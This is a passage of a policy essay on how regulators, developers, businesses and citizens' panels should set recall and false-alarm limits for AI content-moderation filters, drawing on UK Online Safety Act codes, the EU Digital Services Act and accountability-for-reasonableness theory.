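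Commercial services already let the deploying business make part of the choice. Google's Gemini API offers separate blocking levels for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, while Google always blocks some core harms, such as content that endangers children. Giving the business some choice makes sense because it knows whether its product is a homework helper or a tool for crime novelists. But the levels depend on the probability that content is unsafe, not the severity of the harm, so a business can't set a stricter level for nerve gas than for fireworks if both fall under dangerous content.

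Many businesses also can't measure what their settings do. The lawyer Graham Smith's *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) cites a government estimate that the Act covers 25,000 UK providers, 80% of them with fewer than ten employees. A firm that small is unlikely to collect 200 weapons prompts to estimate its filter's recall. It will probably keep the default setting, which leaves the tradeoff to whoever chose that default.

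Regulators can set the same rules for every company, but they are slow. Smith reports that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, told a parliamentary committee that it has to consult, gather robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let firms respond to its decisions. Ofcom proposed wider use of automated detection in June 2025 and announced its decision in November 2026. In roughly the same period, OpenAI moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. If Ofcom had written a threshold for a specific classifier, that classifier might have been obsolete before the rule took effect.

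Meta's Oversight Board shows the strengths and limits of an independent board. Meta created it to review decisions about posts, and funds it through a trust. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations don't. In April 2025, the board criticized Meta for announcing its January changes hastily and outside its usual procedure, without saying publicly what human rights checks it made beforehand, if any. The board also called on Meta to assess whether relying less on automated detection would affect some countries more than others, especially those in armed conflict. These were good questions about a threshold, but the board raised them more than three months after Meta announced the change. A board that mostly hears individual cases also can't tell from those cases how many violations the filter misses.

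The UK National Screening Committee gets involved earlier, reviewing the evidence for a screening programme, inviting public comment, publishing its reasons and advising ministers, who decide. Its members don't profit from selling more tests, and ministers answer to voters. The committee could also say openly that it wanted a lower threshold for bowel cancer screening than the supply of colonoscopies allowed. Filter developers have no obvious equivalent to this committee.

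None of the six has all the knowledge, incentives and legitimacy needed to decide alone, so it makes sense to divide the work. A citizens' panel can judge how bad each outcome would be, and experts can estimate how likely it is. A regulator can use both to set minimum recall for the most serious harms and a limit on false alarms. The developer can then build and test the filter, businesses that deploy it can adjust it within those limits, and an independent board can hear complaints.

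### What British law already fixes

British law contains parts of this arrangement but almost no numbers. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025) recommend that many services use hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an image with those of known child sexual abuse images. The provider should configure the tool so that its performance "strikes an appropriate balance between precision and recall". In doing so, it should consider:

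- the risk of such images on the service, including how common they are
- the share of detected images that are false positives
- how well its other checks find those false positives
- the importance of not reporting innocent people to the National Crime Agency or a foreign police agency.

Under the code, the provider should review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of how it chose that balance. It should also have people review an appropriate proportion of the detected images, starting with those most likely to be false positives, and count the errors they find. The code contains no similar provision for counting the images that the tool missed, so a provider could follow the code closely and still have little idea of the tool's recall.

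For moderation in general, large services and those with several kinds of risk should set targets for speed and accuracy. They should consider severity when they decide which content to review first. But the code doesn't ask for a separate accuracy target for each kind of harm, so a provider could meet its accuracy target with a filter like A.

The *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*, written by the government's science and technology department (DSIT), explains that a provider can meet its duties without following these measures. But the law treats a provider that follows all the relevant measures as having complied, so a lot depends on what "appropriate" means.

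Ofcom's 2025 proposals went beyond hash matching to include automated tools that find material nobody has catalogued yet, for harms such as child abuse images, grooming, fraud and encouragement of suicide. In *Online Safety* (2026), a statement of November 16, Ofcom recommends such tools for child sexual abuse images and promises to consult in spring 2027 on using them for a broader range of harms. It also recommends hash matching for terrorist content. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), the minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that it has 40 days to object. If neither House does, the measures will take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them.

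Ofcom has therefore started with one of the gravest harms, where the image alone is usually enough to show that the content is illegal. This is closer to weighting by severity than to raising average accuracy or worst-category recall, although Ofcom gives no weights. In its work on intimate images shared without consent, Ofcom mostly didn't put a monetary value on the harm to victims, but DSIT reports that it gave that harm "significant weight".

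### Floors for evidence, not for recall

The Online Safety Act also allows Ofcom to order a provider to use accredited technology against terrorist content and child sexual abuse. To be eligible, a tool must meet minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) would have assessors grade the developer's answers to a set of questions. An answer earns 5 points for robust evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and none if the evidence is missing or misleading. The tool must then reach all of these scores:

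| | Minimum score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Performance metrics | 80 |
| Every other objective, such as data quality or security | 40 |
| Each of four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability | 60 |
| Overall, with weights of 30%, 30%, 30% and 10% for the four principles | 60 |

The overall requirement is redundant. A weighted average of four scores that are all at least 60 can't be below 60, so a tool that passes on each principle always passes overall. Whether a tool passes depends only on the four minimums, so even a perfect fairness score can't make up for a robustness score below 60.

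The floor for performance metrics is strict. If five questions covered performance metrics, a tool with four robust answers and one limited one would score 84 and pass, but a second limited answer would lower the score to 68. The points measure the quality of the evidence, not the tool's accuracy. The draft requires evidence that the tool can detect the content and suits its intended use, but it sets no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate. A developer with thorough evidence for a recall of 0.70 might score higher than one with patchy evidence for 0.90. The government published the final standards in September as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

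Ofcom decided against mandatory independent tests of detection tools, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The National Crime Agency had wanted test data with a stated ratio of harmless to illegal material. In its *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to consultation* (2026), Ofcom did not accept that the ratio should be fixed, but agreed that these tools will mostly process harmless content and that test data would ideally reflect this. Without a common test, each developer can choose its own data, so a buyer can't tell whether a tool with a reported recall of 0.90 is really better than one with 0.80.

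### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union emphasizes publication more. Under Article 15 of its Digital Services Act, companies that carry or host users' content must report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Small firms are exempt. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report twice a year and give the figures for each official EU language. Figures for each language could reveal gaps like the one Tan and colleagues found between Singlish and Tamil.

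The two articles don't require a breakdown by kind of harm or specify whether an error is a miss or a false alarm. Meta has reported how often it reverses automated removals, a figure that is easy to count but can be very misleading. Filter A flags 2,845 prompts, of which 1,000, or 35%, are harmless. If one in 20 of the people wrongly blocked appealed and won, the company would reverse 50 decisions and could report an error rate of 1.8%, which would also leave out the 14 missed weapons prompts.

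A more useful duty would require companies to report recall in each harm category and the false positive rate, both estimated from random, human-labelled samples. Companies already label samples for their own purposes, as Meta does to estimate prevalence and precision, so the main extra work would be labelling larger samples for rare harms.

These laws also don't fully cover the kind of chatbot that Filters A and B protect, because legislators wrote them mainly for search engines and services that carry users' posts. Smith notes that ministers now have the power to extend the British Act to illegal AI-generated content.

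### Missing context and unpredictable rules

Civil libertarians object to automated detection because the software often lacks the facts that make content legal or illegal. In SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), Smith argues that a tool has access only to the post and perhaps some other data from the platform, while guilt or innocence may depend on other information. A message that offers to double someone's money could be fraud, a joke between friends or a quotation in a warning about fraud. Smith adds that it doesn't take many false positives to interfere disproportionately with free expression.

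This objection is much stronger for some harms than for others. A match with a known child abuse image needs little context, provided that the database is right. Even there, respondents to Ofcom's consultation on intimate images worried about databases containing unchecked images. Terrorist content is harder to judge because the same video may appear as propaganda or as news. Ofcom agrees that it can require nuanced judgement, but its accuracy standards apply the same general principles to both kinds of content. A chatbot has just as little context, since a student and a bomber may type the same question about explosives.

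Smith also objects on rule-of-law grounds. European human rights law requires restrictions on speech to be predictable, so people should be able to tell in advance whether a platform is likely to remove what they post. But Ofcom leaves each provider to decide how many false positives are acceptable and how much of the detected content people should review. Two similar services could therefore make very different choices, and Ofcom has acknowledged that the effects on free expression could vary significantly.

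Publishing a recall floor and a false-positive limit would help with part of this problem. A court could judge whether wrongly blocking 1% of harmless posts was proportionate, but it can hardly judge an unspecified "appropriate balance". Users still wouldn't know whether a particular post would be in that 1%. Predictability for individuals depends on clear definitions, with examples of what the policy allows, and on appeals that correct mistakes quickly. Ofcom also has a reason to avoid numbers, since a single false-positive limit would be too strict for some services and too loose for others. It could instead set limits for a few kinds of service and require the rest to publish their own.

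### Accountability for reasonableness

People who disagree about the right weights may still be able to agree on a fair way to set them. Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed such a procedure for health insurers and health services, which can't pay for every treatment. Their account, called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

- Publicity: the organization publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
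- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting everyone's needs within the available resources.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the organization can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the organization meets the first three conditions.

A patient who disagrees with an insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment can still see that the decision rested on evidence about benefits and costs, argue against the decision, and check whether the insurer treated similar patients the same way.

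Existing arrangements for filters meet only some of the conditions. Meta gave public reasons for its change in January 2025, but it didn't say how many misses it would accept for each mistake avoided. Ofcom's hash-matching code requires written reasons, regular reviews and a complaints process, and Ofcom can enforce the underlying duties. But the code doesn't require providers to publish those reasons, so someone whose holiday photo matched an illegal image by mistake couldn't read the provider's reasons for accepting that risk.

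Critics doubt that these conditions are enough to make a decision fair. Annette Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, questions how following the procedure would make the outcome fair and not just legitimate. Alex Friedman (2008), in *Beyond Accountability for Reasonableness*, particularly criticizes the relevance condition, because people who disagree about values may also disagree about which reasons count. For filters, the condition rules out some bad reasons, such as ignoring self-harm because the users affected are unprofitable. But it doesn't settle the choice between Filters A and B, because preventing the most harm overall and protecting people from the gravest harms are both relevant reasons.

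The conditions also don't guarantee that the people affected can take part, and the experts or managers who run the process may dominate it. In 2005, Jennifer Gibson, Douglas Martin and Peter Singer, who studied priority setting in hospitals, proposed a fifth condition, that organizations should try to reduce differences in power between participants. This condition seems at least as important for AI companies as for hospitals, because a developer has far more data and staff than a group for bereaved parents. Paying for independent statisticians to advise such groups would be one way to meet it.

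### The procedure applied to Filters A and B

Suppose a regulator, a developer and a citizens' panel use these conditions to choose between the two filters. They first define the categories, before anyone has seen the test results, because redrawing them can reverse the filters' ranking. They keep harassment, self-harm and weapons as separate categories because each has different victims and calls for a different response. They also publish examples of what belongs in each category.

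Next, the panel considers how bad a miss would be. Experts first estimate how often a missed prompt leads to injury or death. The members can't agree on exact severity weights, but with a harassment miss counted as 1, most accept 5 to 20 for a self-harm miss and 10 to 100 for a weapons miss. B's extra harassment misses add 170 units of harm, while its better detection of self-harm and weapons prevents 180 units at the bottom of these ranges and 1,380 at the top. B is therefore better for everyone who accepts the ranges, though only barely at the lowest weights. Anyone who prefers A has to argue for still lower weights, which the panel can debate openly.

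The regulator then turns these judgements into the limits used earlier, a recall floor of 0.80 for each category and at most 1,000 false alarms. Only Filter B appears to pass, and 20 weapons prompts are too few to prove that it does. The regulator could license B provisionally while an outside laboratory writes around 200 new weapons prompts and tests the filter on them. The developer shouldn't see these prompts in advance, because it could then train the filter to pass the test.

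The developer publishes recall for each category with its margin of error, along with the number of harmless prompts blocked and their subjects. It also publishes the severity ranges and the reasons for them. It can report pooled recall too, but doesn't base any decision on it.

Appeals are harder to organize fairly because not everyone the filter harms can complain. People can appeal when the filter blocks their harmless questions, but a stranger endangered by a missed weapons request doesn't know about it, and someone who took their own life can't appeal. A developer that revised the filter only in response to appeals would gradually raise the thresholds for blocking the gravest harms. The board that hears appeals should therefore also review a random sample of the prompts that got through, and someone should have the job of representing people who can't complain.

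Now suppose many people report that death threats are getting past Filter B. When the developer separates threats from insults, as in the earlier example, it finds that B catches only half of the threats, while A catches 90%. The panel decides that a missed threat is as bad as five missed insults, and the comparison changes:

| | At the lowest weights | At the highest weights |
|---|---|---|
| Extra harm from B's misses (90 insults, 80 threats) | 490 | 490 |
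| Extra harm from A's misses (14 self-harm, 11 weapons) | 180 | 1,380 |
| Better filter | A | B |

The ranges no longer settle the matter. With a floor of 0.80 for threats as well, neither filter qualifies.

The developer might be able to combine the filters, using A to detect harassment and B to detect self-harm and weapons. Pooled scores alone would not reveal this option. The combined filter would catch 1,870 of the 2,000 harmful prompts, more than either filter alone, with recall of at least 0.85 in every category. If each filter's false alarms were split evenly among the three original categories, the combination would raise about 1,000 false alarms. But if 900 of A's false alarms came from harassment, it would raise nearly 1,600 and exceed the limit. The developer would have to test the combination and pay to run two classifiers.

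A review every six or twelve months would repeat these steps with new prompts. The panel's weights may remain valid for several years, but the recall figures will be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model or people find new ways to phrase their requests.

### Secrecy, commercial pressure and borders

Publishing results by category could show people seeking weapons which chatbot to use. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often tell the maker privately and publish once there has been time for a repair. A developer could likewise tell the regulator at once that a category has fallen below its floor, and tell the public after fixing it. The public needs the floors, the severity weights and the overall results, but not the thresholds or the wording of the prompts that got through, which an auditor can check in confidence. Secrecy is much harder to justify for harassment,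 because few harassers choose a chatbot for its weak filter and victims have a strong claim to know how well the filter protects them.

Commercial pressure can make a developer too lax about one harm and too strict about another. A floor that applies to every company removes the advantage of going below it. The false-alarm limit is just as necessary because the easiest way to meet a floor is to block more. Regulators have incentives of their own, because the public is more likely to blame them for an attack than for thousands of unanswered questions. Smith describes pressure on Ofcom from supporters of the Act, who call it too cautious, and from critics, who complain that the system is bound to remove too much. Fixing both limits in advance would make it harder for Ofcom to give in to either side.

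Countries disagree even about whether a government may require automated detection. The Digital Services Act forbids general obligations to monitor users, whereas SCL points out that Britain is moving towards more proactive detection. Many American politicians regard both the European and British laws as overreach. Definitions differ too. Google told Ofcom that "terrorism content" doesn't mean the same thing everywhere.

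For harms that stay mostly within one country, developers can follow local decisions. If one country wants a recall floor of 0.90 for harassment and another prefers a floor of 0.70 to allow more open debate, the same classifier can use a different threshold in each. This works badly for threats sent across borders, and it would be dangerous in a country whose government defines criticism as harassment. A developer that follows local decisions should still refuse to block speech that international human rights law protects.

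Weapons requests need a minimum recall that all countries share. If one country allowed a recall of 0.30 and its neighbours required 0.85, an attacker could connect through the first country and use the answer in any of the others. Governments may agree on this more easily than on harassment, because few want their citizens to face attacks that another country's filter could have stopped. Until they do, a developer that serves many countries can apply the strictest weapons minimum everywhere, though chemistry students in countries that require less would also get more refusals.
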